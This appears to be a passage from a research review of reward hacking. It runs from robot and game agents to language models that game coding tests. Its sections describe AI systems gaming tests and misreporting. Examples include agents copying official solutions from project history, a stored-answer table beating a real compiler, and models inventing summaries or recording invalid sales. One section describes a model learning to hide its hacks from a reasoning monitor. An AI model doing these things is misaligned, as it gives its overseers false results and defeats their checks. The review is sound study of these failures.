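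The inference is plausible, and it comes from writers who otherwise stress how persistent exploits are, but the evidence for it is indirect. The better-prepared agent was reported not to have used the trick, rather than to have used it and then given it up. Baker and colleagues also ran each training condition only once, so chance could have contributed to the difference. The agent's advantage came from imitating people who already knew how to craft, which is a different kind of capability from searching harder for reward.

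The two accounts also differ on how much the trick hurt the weaker agent's learning. Dharna and colleagues report a hypothesis that it was the main reason the agent failed to learn even the prerequisites for a pickaxe. Baker and colleagues write that the agent learned everything up to mining iron ore and making furnaces. They attribute its failure to go further to the very low chance that the network would smelt iron in the first place. Mining iron ore requires a working pickaxe, so the accounts either describe different runs or conflict. Jeff Clune co-wrote both, so the later one probably draws on first-hand knowledge of the project, but it doesn't explain the discrepancy.

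### What makes a proxy hackable

The comparison so far has set one exploit against one intended behaviour. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked more generally when an increase in the proxy reward could mean a decrease in the true reward. Let J₁(π) be the total that a policy π earns on average under the true reward, and J₂(π) the total it earns under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

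J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

This means that switching from some policy π′ to another policy π raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable.

Both inequalities are strict, so a table shove that earns exactly the same proxy reward as a push does not satisfy the definition. The shove does satisfy it when compared with a push that is one step slower, provided that the true reward favours the slow push over moving the table. The flipped brick also qualifies, although it earns less than a good stack. On the figures used earlier, an arm that stacks the brick in one attempt out of ten and otherwise earns nothing averages about 11, well below the flip's 32.5, yet the designer would prefer that arm. The definition covers every possible pair of policies, so hackability is much more common than an exploit that earns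 more than the intended behaviour at its best.

Skalse and colleagues show how easily a proxy becomes hackable with the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, and chance plays no part in which rooms get cleaned, the rewards are unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher on the proxy and lower for the owner than another choice. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic alone, the rewards become hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner.

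Their main theorem implies that even the safer of these proxies fails once the robot may act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times out of ten. The first scores 1 on the proxy and the second 0.9, but to the owner they are worth 1 and 1.9. The proxy values a clean attic and a clean bedroom equally, so a slightly lower chance of cleaning the bedroom gives the worse robot the higher score.

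The theorem states that if a set of policies contains an open set, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on the full set are equivalent on it. A set is open if, for each policy in it, it also contains every policy whose action probabilities differ by a small enough amount. A reward is trivial if every policy in the set earns the same total, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank the policies in the same order. An unhackable proxy must therefore either give every policy the same total or rank the policies exactly as the true reward does.

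The proof relies on total reward being a weighted sum. A policy's total is found by counting how often on average it takes each action in each situation, with later occasions counting slightly less, then multiplying each count by the corresponding reward and adding the results. Each reward function therefore has a direction in which its total rises fastest as the counts change. Unless the two directions are the same, some small change in the counts raises one total and lowers the other, and an open set always has room for that change.

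The theorem assumes finitely many situations, all reachable, and finitely many actions, at least two. It also assumes that the reward depends only on the current situation and action. It places no condition on how the environment behaves. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that come close to the highest possible proxy reward, or only policies that act almost without randomness, because both sets contain open sets.

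For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that every true reward has some non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that the policies' lists of counts must not all lie on one straight line, a condition their proof had used without stating. It also proves a counterpart of the main theorem for errors in a model of the environment, such as a simulator, where one policy can look better than another in the model but be worse in reality. That result applies more directly to a table that slides when the designers assumed it would stay still.

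Simulated arms don't exactly meet the theorem's assumptions, because their joints move through a continuous range of positions. Skalse and colleagues leave such environments to future work. The theorem therefore doesn't prove anything about these arms, but it is still a good reason to doubt that any practical reward for manipulation is unhackable.

### Why training may never reach an exploit

A hackable proxy need not lead to an exploit. The theorem shows that the set contains a bad pair of policies, but it makes no assumption about which policies training passes through. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and that with some care designers have so far usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice. They also call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts behaviour that would be excellent by the true reward but scores badly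 on the proxy. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Training on the proxy is very unlikely to find such behaviour, so its existence does little harm.

The definition also ignores the size of the loss. A pair of rewards counts as hackable whether they disagree only about which of two nearly identical grasps is better or about whether to grasp at all. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes this criticism, arguing that knowing a pair is hackable is not enough to predict whether the trained policy will perform well or badly.

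*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a narrower definition from Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) that comes closer to what a designer needs to know. The definition applies to a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, such as one for an arm that already does the task tolerably. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. On the illustrative figures for the bricks, the policy that maximises the proxy stacks them, so the flip would not make the proxy hackable in this sense. If moving the table delivers the block faster than any push, the proxy would be hackable, because the policy that maximises it moves the table and earns less true reward than an adequate pusher.

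Even when an exploit earns more than any other behaviour, the arm can learn it only if it finds it. Exploration may never produce a shove strong enough to slide the table, or may produce one so rarely that the arm masters pushing first. The intended behaviour can then be a local optimum. Suppose again that a push earns −15 and a well-executed shove earns −10. A weak shove that moves the table a little and leaves the block short of the target for most of the attempt might earn −40. Small changes to a good push then lower the reward, so the arm keeps pushing. Its designer sees a well-behaved robot and no sign that a higher-scoring exploit exists. A learner that explores more widely would be more likely to find the exploit.

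Skalse and colleagues cite a case of this kind from Half-Cheetah, a much-studied task in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues showed that the robot could learn to cartwheel instead, and the cartwheel outscored all earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. Many research groups had trained robots under the same reward for years without finding this higher-scoring behaviour. Finding no exploit in past runs is therefore weak evidence that the reward is sound, and it is weaker still when the next learner searches differently or for much longer.

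## Checking whether the repair holds

If an exploit is a bug, it should end when engineers correct the fault behind it. The flipped brick and the hovering hand are the best evidence for this among the manipulation cases, because the designers in both cases described what happened afterwards.

### Repairs that appear to have held

Popov and colleagues' final arm stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starts. It did better on parts of the task, grasping a brick from 99.2% of starts and stacking one already in its gripper from 98.2%. An arm that only flipped the brick would have failed the stacking test, so the designers evidently removed the flip.

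The exploit was easy to eliminate, but the paper does not describe how the designers did it or state which of their rewards trained the arm they tested. They may have moved the reference point. They also trained arms on a reward for the finished stack alone, starting attempts at points along a successful path. That reward has no grasping term that a flip could satisfy. Training with it took about a million steps of experience, compared with nearly ten million for the shaped reward. If the tested arm was trained this way, the designers removed the faulty term rather than correcting it.

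OpenAI responded to the hovering hand by adding the lines that helped viewers judge depth. In a passage that Dharna and colleagues quote, OpenAI says it "addressed this particular problem" this way. It published no figure for how often the robot grasped objects afterwards, so the evidence shows that viewers were no longer fooled by this one illusion, but not that the robot learned the task.

These cases suggest that designers can usually remove an exploit they know about. They are weaker evidence that no other exploit would have followed, because neither team reports training for long after the repair. Published anecdotes can also make repairs look less successful than they are. A repair that works and is followed by nothing unusual is less interesting to report, so collections of exploits probably contain too few such repairs.

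### Hide-and-seek after the boundary went up

The clearest case of a new exploit after a repair comes from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), in which two teams of simulated agents learned to play hide-and-seek among boxes, ramps and walls. At each step the hiders earned 1 if all of them were out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. Each attempt lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and neither team earned anything, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

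The earliest versions of the playground had no boundary. Dharna and colleagues say the hiders grabbed a wall and ran backwards with it indefinitely, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, and so always won. In OpenAI's own list of surprises, as reproduced by the technology site Packt Hub, the hiders ran off with a box instead, and did so only "in rare cases". The developers added a penalty for leaving the play area and, according to Dharna and colleagues, also built walls around it. In the published version, an agent that strayed too far outside an 18-metre square received a reward of −10.

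A penalty only discourages a behaviour, whereas a solid wall prevents it. A hider earns 2 more for each step it stays hidden than for each step it is seen. If the penalty of 10 applied once for each step outside, a hider that gained six extra hidden steps by spending one step outside would still end up 2 ahead. Dharna and colleagues suppose that the developers kept the penalty as a backup in case agents got past the walls.

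There are no reports of hiders running away after that. For a long time, the agents did what the researchers had hoped. After about 25 million attempts, hiders built shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to get in, and 10 million later the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. The researchers expected locking the ramps away to be the last new strategy.

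After 380 million attempts in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. The simulator let agents apply a force to themselves whether or not they were touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box and gripping it could move both itself and the box.

The agents also exploited the simulated physics in other ways. Hiders pushed ramps into a corner at an angle that made the ramps pass through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. The account by Dharna and colleagues implies that this was one of the walls that stopped the hiders from running away. If so, the next exploit relied partly on the repair. Seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them upwards.

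The boundary did not cause box surfing, which came from an unrelated rule about forces. The repair worked in the narrow sense that the exploit it targeted never came back. But if that exploit were only a bug, fixing it should also have ended the problem, and exploits continued in this environment. OpenAI wrote more generally in its announcement that agents "quite often" find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

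Box surfing appeared so late that anyone who had stopped training after 110 million attempts would have missed it and might have judged the playground sound. At 240 steps each, 380 million attempts come to about 91 billion steps, roughly 9,000 times the experience Popov and colleagues needed to train their arm. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the search that found no further trouble with the bricks was far shorter.

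The researchers presented box surfing as one of six strategies that emerged from competition, not as a fault to repair, and left the hiders to respond. The hiders learned to lock every box before building their shelter, but their reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. The seekers were in fact finding the hiders, so the reward measured what it was supposed to measure. Box surfing counts as an exploit only because, as Dharna and colleagues put it, the designers wanted strategies that did not rely on flaws in the physics engine.

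### Two StarCraft exploits in an uncertain order

The chronology is doubtful in a second case that is often presented as a chain of repair and exploit. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) turned small battles from *StarCraft II* into a test of cooperation. A separate learned agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in player controls the other. By default the agents earn a shaped reward, and *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual weights as 1 for each point of damage to enemies, 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for a win.

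Some enemies have shields that absorb damage and grow back when nobody is shooting at them. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to leave these enemies alive, wait for the shields to recover and shoot the shields down again. If a shield holds 50 points, for example, each cycle earns 50, and four cycles earn as much as winning. The agents can still win if they kill the enemy before the time limit, when an unfinished battle counts as a defeat.

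In the other exploit, agents ran out of the controlled zone and the game's built-in player fought for them. Dharna and colleagues say this happened after the developers had patched the shield exploit. But Jakob Foerster, whose recollection they print, places it in "the first experiments training agents to solve SMAC without reward shaping". SMAC is the benchmark's abbreviation.

Foerster's phrase could mean that these were the first experiments, in which case the agents left the zone before anyone had patched the shields. It could also mean that they were only the first without reward shaping. They may then have come later, and dropping the shaped reward could have been the patch, since agents that get 1 for a win and −1 for a loss earn nothing for recharged shields. The published benchmark offers both rewards and recommends the shaped one, which is compatible with either order.

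The case therefore cannot show that a repair was followed by a new exploit. Even if the 2026 retelling has the order right, agents could leave the zone from the start, so patching the shields did not create that opportunity. The case is better evidence of how hard it is to block every way of taking the same shortcut. Samvelyan and colleagues let agents attack only enemies within shooting range, partly to limit their use of a built-in command that makes units advance on distant enemies by themselves. But they missed another way for agents to rely on the game's built-in behavior.

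### Noticing an exploit and tracing its cause

Designers have to notice an exploit before they can repair it. In Foerster's account, rewards were rising and the team thought training was going to plan. They discovered the problem only when they watched the battles. The built-in player is competent and was winning battles on the agents' behalf, so the benchmark's official measure, the share of battles won, would presumably have risen too.

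Designers also have to find the cause, which is sometimes obvious. The *Pokémon Red* agent stood beside animated water and flowers, and anyone looking at the screen could see why. Dharna and colleagues point out that the problem required a reward for novelty, random animation, and an agent that received raw pixels. Changing any one of these would have freed the agent, but they warn that replacing the pixels with descriptions of what is on the screen might have led it to some other endless source of novelty.

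In other cases, researchers can't fully identify the cause. Dharna and colleagues describe an attempt by Dennis and colleagues to train simulated robots with a method called PAIRED. A program called the adversary applied forces to the joints of two learning robots, the protagonist and the antagonist, and was rewarded based on how much the antagonist outscored the protagonist. This was meant to create difficult but manageable conditions that would make the protagonist more robust. Instead, the adversary appeared to apply much stronger forces to the protagonist and make things easy for the antagonist. The researchers never fully established how it told the two robots apart, and training in this setting did not work.

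Some repairs make the next exploit harder to notice. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. In this run, a language model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and training penalised it for shortcuts it discussed in that reasoning.

During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Checking the reasoning alone would therefore have suggested that the penalty had worked. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training signal, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

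A rough calculation shows how misleading the drop in wording about hacks was. If the number of hacks grew in proportion to the suspicious features of the solutions, 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80.

The figures do not carry over to manipulation, because a simulated arm has no written reasoning to suppress, but the mechanism is more general. The penalty was for mentioning a shortcut, and a model can avoid such a penalty by not mentioning the shortcut. OpenAI's depth lines instead gave the judges more information about what the hand was doing, and only this second kind of repair makes a later exploit easier to catch.

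### A repair with a proof behind it

Designers who know the cause of an exploit still have to change the reward without creating another exploit. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping rewards in the potential-based form described earlier don't change which policy is best. In this form, the agent earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a step from situation s to situation s′, where Φ is the designer's score for each situation.

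Let s₀ be the starting situation, s₁ the situation after one step, and so on. Over three steps, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The scores for s₁ and s₂ cancel, as do all intermediate scores over any number of steps. With the final score set to zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the attempt began. A policy that earned J(π) on average without shaping now earns J(π) minus the average starting score. Every policy loses the same amount, so their ranking and the gaps between them stay the same.

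Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that adding any extra reward without this form changes which policy is best in at least one task. A designer who does not know exactly how the simulated world behaves therefore has no guarantee that any other form is safe.

In the StarCraft shield example, suppose that winning is the real objective and damage is rewarded only to guide learning. Let Φ be minus the combined health and shields of the enemy, and let γ be 1 for simplicity. The agents then gain 50 for shooting away 50 points of shield and lose 50 when the shield grows back, so a complete cycle adds nothing. The original reward counted the damage but not the recovery, so the agents gained reward from each cycle.

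This form would also have limited the damage from the wrong reference point on the brick. In the earlier calculation, the flip earned 32.5 because the arm collected the grasping reward again at every step. If the brick counting as grasped instead raised Φ by 0.25, the flip would earn about 0.25 once, and the arm would lose it by the end of the attempt. The flip might still slow down learning, since an unskilled arm would get a small reward for it well before it could stack anything. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers which policy is best, not how easily training finds it.

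Potential-based shaping cannot fix a wrong success check, because it preserves whichever policy is best under the original reward, even one that exploits that reward. In the earlier moved-table example, a fast shove earned −10 and a push earned −15. Shaping shifts both totals equally, so the shove stays 5 ahead.

Choosing a Φ that drops when the table moves does not help. The arm would lose reward as the table slid, but it would regain the same amount, after discounting, when the attempt ended and Φ returned to zero. To make the push more rewarding, the designer would have to change the underlying reward, for example by refusing to count a delivery if the table has shifted. That closes the known gap, but the check might have others. A better shaping reward could not have kept the StarCraft agents inside the controlled zone either, because in Foerster's account they were training without shaping.

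### Having a language model revise the reward

If repairs recur because reward design is slow trial and error, automating the process might help. Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues presented an influential early attempt, a system called Eureka, in 2023. The language model GPT-4 read the code of a simulated task and wrote several candidate reward functions. Eureka trained a policy on each, scored the policies on a separate measure of task performance, and gave GPT-4 the scores along with a record of how each part of the reward had changed during training. GPT-4 then revised the best candidate, and the cycle repeated. Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, many of which involved manipulation with robot hands.

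A system like this should handle the flipped brick well. If a candidate reward measured the wrong point, the arm would collect plenty of grasping reward but finish no stacks. It would score poorly on the separate measure, and the record of the reward's parts would show where the fault was. Popov and colleagues spotted faults and rewrote the reward themselves, but this system could repeat that cycle without a person.

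Automated reward design would not fix the moved-table exploit if the success check tests only whether the block reached the target. A reward that teaches the arm to shove the table would score as well as one that teaches it to push the block, and better if shoving succeeds more often, so the system would keep that reward and refine it. Automation adds a search over reward functions to the existing search over policies, and both rely on the same success check. A language model could revise the check too, but something else would then have to determine whether the revision was an improvement.

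The comparison with human experts measured task performance, not the number of repairs avoided. To measure that number, researchers would need to watch the trained policies after each revision, count the exploits that the task measure had accepted, and do the same for human-written rewards with equal amounts of training.

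## Measuring whether stronger agents exploit more

The two readings differ on whether stronger agents will exploit a faulty reward more often, or do more damage when they exploit it. To test this, researchers have to vary an agent's capability while leaving the fault in place. Several groups have tried this, mostly outside robotics, and their results conflict, partly because they measured different things.

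An exploit can get worse in four ways: agents can use it more often, or it can lower the true reward more, become harder to notice, or do more harm beyond the task. These don't always increase together. Suppose a weak agent controlling a robot arm shoves the table in half of its attempts, and a stronger agent does so in a tenth. The stronger agent exploits less, but a designer who watches five attempts would miss the exploit 59% of the time, compared with 3% for the weaker agent.

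### Nine faulty rewards in four simulators

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the first systematic test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using four simulated tasks, none of which involved manipulation. One agent controlled some of the cars on a road network, and another set social-distancing rules during an epidemic simulated with data from Austin, Texas. A third flew the plane in the Atari game *Riverraid*, and a fourth gave insulin to a patient with diabetes.

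The researchers wrote nine proxy rewards for these tasks, trained agents on each, and judged the agents by a separate true reward. Some proxies weighted relevant factors incorrectly, such as by penalising lane changes too lightly. Others substituted a different quantity, such as average speed in place of average journey time, and one monitored traffic only near a junction.

The researchers mainly measured capability by the size of the agent's neural networks, which they varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. They also tested three other kinds of capability, each in one environment: training time in *Riverraid*, the precision of the agent's actions in traffic, and the accuracy of its observations in the epidemic, where more random testing gave a more accurate estimate of infections.

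Skalse and colleagues counted exploitation in five of the nine settings: three in traffic, one in the epidemic and one in insulin dosing. In all of these except insulin dosing, the true reward dropped suddenly once the networks passed a certain size.

In one traffic case, cars had to merge onto a highway from a side road, and the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the side road and never merged. Suppose 21 cars average 20 metres per second when one of them merges. If that car stops instead and the other 20 speed up to 22, the average rises to about 21, even though the stopped car never arrives.

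Tests on the smaller networks would have given little warning of this. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from visible trends cannot catch every case of reward hacking. A sudden change makes sense when the exploit is a separate behaviour rather than an extreme version of the intended one, as with a car that either merges or stays where it is.

The other kinds of capability gave less dramatic results. Agents with larger networks did not exploit either *Riverraid* proxy, but when the researchers trained an agent on the game for longer, the proxy and true rewards both rose at first and then the true reward fell. More precise actions in the traffic simulation and better observations in the epidemic simulation also lowered the true reward, though only slightly in the epidemic. The proxy reward did not clearly rise in either case, so these two results are hard to explain as better optimisation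 of the proxy.

Greater capability sometimes raised the true reward. In *Riverraid*, the true reward was the game's own score, while one proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive and shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they scored more points. Some agents, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level while the game ran on. As with the moved table, the designers had not intended the simulation to allow this.

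The researchers made these proxies faulty on purpose, so five out of nine does not estimate how often rewards fail in general. Some of the losses also depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment, based on $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used enough extra insulin to make treatment more expensive. Many patients would call that an improvement. The merging case is stronger evidence, because few people would defend leaving a driver stuck on a side road.

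Pan and colleagues also tested whether a program could detect the exploits by comparing each agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. On a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, the detector that did best on the epidemic simulation scored 88% there but 57% on one of the traffic settings. Every detector they reported scored below 60% in at least one setting. Exploits were therefore hard to detect from actions alone, but the researchers did not test whether larger networks' exploits were harder to detect.

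### An exploit that needed a better explorer

In the dungeon game *NetHack*, an agent with stronger exploration seems to have found an exploit that earlier methods missed. One of the game's standard research tasks gives an agent a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. The reward is so rare that no earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations.

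*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) added a second reward to encourage exploration. Its reward model was trained much like the hovering hand's, except that a language model chose between pairs of the game's text messages. An agent trained on both rewards completed the task in about 30% of attempts, though Dharna and colleagues give the figure as 40%.

But the agent almost never left the first level. It survived there for thousands of turns until it met a monster called a yellow mold, which it killed and ate. Eating the corpse causes hallucinations, which made monsters look like other characters. The agent stood peacefully beside one until it looked like the oracle. The success check tested only appearances, so it counted this as success.

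According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers speculated that their method explored more deeply and so took the agent to rarer parts of the game. This is plausible, since an agent that dies early will rarely meet the right monster. But the experiment did not isolate capability, because the second reward changed the agent's goal as well as how well it explored. Klissarov and colleagues call the result "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards produced an exploit when combined, though each led to reasonable behaviour separately.

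Capability did not make the exploit inevitable. Rewording the instructions to the language model, without much changing their meaning, led the agent to learn to go down the dungeon and find the real oracle. In a further test that counted success only when the agent was not hallucinating, the method still performed well, though with a lower success rate, so this exploit could also be fixed.

### Optimising a robot arm further

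No published study appears to have varied the size or skill of a manipulation policy while holding a faulty reward fixed. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it varied the reward and how far the policy was optimised.

A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Its reward came from Robometer, a model that scores camera images of the arm against a written instruction. The starting policy opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the drawer above instead in 14.1%. After 5,040 training attempts, successes had risen by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Repeating the training with a reward based on the simulator's own record of task completion raised successes by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which was within the margin of error. The increase in wrong-drawer failures therefore came from the Robometer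 reward.

This happened because Robometer initially gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average for all attempts was only 0.32. Most attempts achieved little and scored low. Training moved the policy away from those failures and towards both of the higher-scoring outcomes.

Luo, Xu and colleagues describe this with a formula for a policy that maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from its starting behaviour. If an outcome begins with a share p of attempts and always scores r, its share after optimisation is proportional to

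p × e^(r/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. A smaller β means stronger optimisation.

Suppose every attempt scored exactly the average for its outcome. The remaining failures would then score about 0.18. When 1/β is 2, wrong-drawer failures rise from 14% to 23% of attempts and successes from 17% to 30%. With stronger optimisation, wrong-drawer failures peak at about 37%. They then decline, falling below 4% when 1/β reaches 100, because the remaining failures have become rare and successes score slightly more than wrong-drawer failures. Real scores vary within each outcome, so these figures are only an illustration. They show that an exploit that earns less than the intended behaviour, and so should eventually fade, can first become much more common.

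In the drawer experiments, wrong-drawer failures became more common at every checkpoint as the policy moved further from its starting point. In a variant where training could only choose among fixed patterns of behaviour, some of the highest-scoring patterns opened the wrong drawer. Stronger optimisation favoured those patterns more heavily, and the success rate fell.

A second task shows that optimisation can also remove an exploit. The arm had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy. In one arrangement of the cubes, training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, it cut them from 18% to zero. The researchers had predicted all three results from the untrained policy's scores.

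The drawer exploit was also easy to miss because the success rate rose during training and Robometer seemed accurate. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Robometer scored 0.85 at telling successes from failures in general, but only 0.54 at telling successes from wrong-drawer failures.

### Stronger programmers and hidden tests

Evidence from 2026 on language models includes direct comparisons of weaker and stronger agents, many on programming tasks. In those tasks, automated tests determine success, as the success check does for the simulated robot arm.

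*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 large tasks, ranging from a small data parser to the core of an operating system. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not tests that combined those features. The researchers measured reward hacking as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. One database program handled each kind of query alone but failed when a query combined several. It passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 percentage points.

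All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Those with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had smaller gaps, though no model's gap reached zero. This seems to favour the bug reading, but most of the gap came from features that failed to work together, which a weak programmer can cause without taking any shortcut. Deliberate exploits were rare. The result shows that stronger models came closer to what the user wanted, but it is weaker evidence about how often they would use a loophole they had found.

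Giving agents more rounds to revise their programs had a different effect from using a better model. The gap did not reliably close, and among the worst runs it often widened. In one run, an agent had written a real compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had 7,900 lines and passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Because the search program ranked candidates by visible tests alone, it ranked a 2,900-line table of stored answers above the compiler. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

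The gap also grew with task size. Its 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length. Program length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. Still, if people give stronger models longer tasks, the gap may not shrink in practice.

### What raised and lowered exploit rates

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested more directly whether models are willing to exploit. They built eight settings with easy exploits, so that weaker models could carry them out too. In one, a model has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty and the grading code checks only the format of the answers. The model exploits this if it invents a summary without mentioning the missing article. In another setting, a model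 can reach a sales quota only by recording invalid sales.

Every frontier model tested exploited its instructions at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. Most of the models dated from 2025, so these rates may not describe current models.

The clearest increase came from reinforcement learning that trains a model to reason before it answers. In four pairs of openly available models, the version with this training exploited between 32% and 170% more often than the version without it. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because the versions without the training sometimes made too little progress on the more complicated tasks to exploit anything.

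More reasoning during use had a weaker effect. All six models in this comparison exploited more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the margins of error overlapped. The two Claude models exploited at least as often with no reasoning as at either effort level.

Explicit instructions not to use a particular exploit lowered the rate of exploitation for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Permission to abandon or skip an impossible task greatly lowered the rate for models from OpenAI and xAI, but had little effect on the others or slightly raised their rates. Neither measure eliminated exploitation. The researchers add that real developers would not know every exploit in advance, so they could not write such precise instructions.

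### A rise and a fall across model releases

The most recent comparison, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), covers models released up to autumn 2026. It examined 3,810 attempts that had passed tests of AI agents, using language-model judges to look for evidence that the agent had knowingly exploited the test.

The largest increases were on SWEBench Pro, where agents modify existing software projects. Among tasks that all the compared models passed, the share with at least one confirmed exploit rose from 24% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, and from 2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The most common exploit was finding the official solution in the project's stored history. Among the tasks that both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed, there were 70 where only GPT-5.6 Sol used an exploit and one where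 only GPT-5.1 did.

The next releases reversed the trend, with the rate falling to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Some of this drop could be an artefact of counting only passed tasks, because a model that stops exploiting a task may fail it. But Fable 5's rate was still 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, so this effect explains little of the drop from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

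Luo, Luu and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better alignment, because they had not made sure that every model had the same access to the internet and to the projects' history. Some models may have been unable to reach the official solution and copy it. The same problem weakens the evidence for the earlier rise. The figures show that exploit rates need not increase with every release, but they don't show whether the cause was the model or the conditions it ran in.

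### Ability, training and the difficulty of the task

Comparisons between released models are hard to interpret because the models differ in much more than capability. The review *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) draws no general conclusion about the effect of model size from these comparisons, because training, instructions and the mix of tasks also vary.

A low exploit rate can also mean that an agent got nothing done. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Kimi K2.5 took them in about 21% of its 178 runs, but 99 of those runs produced no experimental results. In the remaining runs, its rate was 47%. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a hack rate of only 0.08 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model in a coding experiment. Hacking became visible there only in models that also showed measurable signs of representing how the evaluator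 worked. An agent below some threshold of ability may therefore look safe because it can't yet find or use the loophole.

Even when researchers vary model size directly, the result can depend on the training algorithm. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained on an easily exploited reward with three algorithms. With RLOO, the hacking rate was 67–68% at both sizes, but damage to the handling of harmless queries rose from 79.5% in the smaller model to 86.1% in the larger one. With DAPO, that damage fell from 78.2% in the smaller model to 73.9% in the larger one.

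The difficulty of the task relative to the agent may explain some of these conflicts. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with another model judging its answers. The judge sometimes accepted worthless responses, such as a single bracket. These responses were too rare to study naturally, so the researchers first trained the model to produce some of them occasionally. For each response, they multiplied how often the model gave it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the response with the highest product took hold first.

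Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight tries, and never on those it had solved five to seven times. The training method gave the model eight attempts at each problem and rewarded each answer relative to the others. If a share q of the eight answers earns the reward, each of those answers strengthens the behaviour behind it in proportion to

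√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

This comes to about 2.5 when a worthless answer is the only one of the eight that the judge accepts, and about 0.35 when six correct answers also earn the reward. Each success therefore reinforces the exploit much less in the second case.

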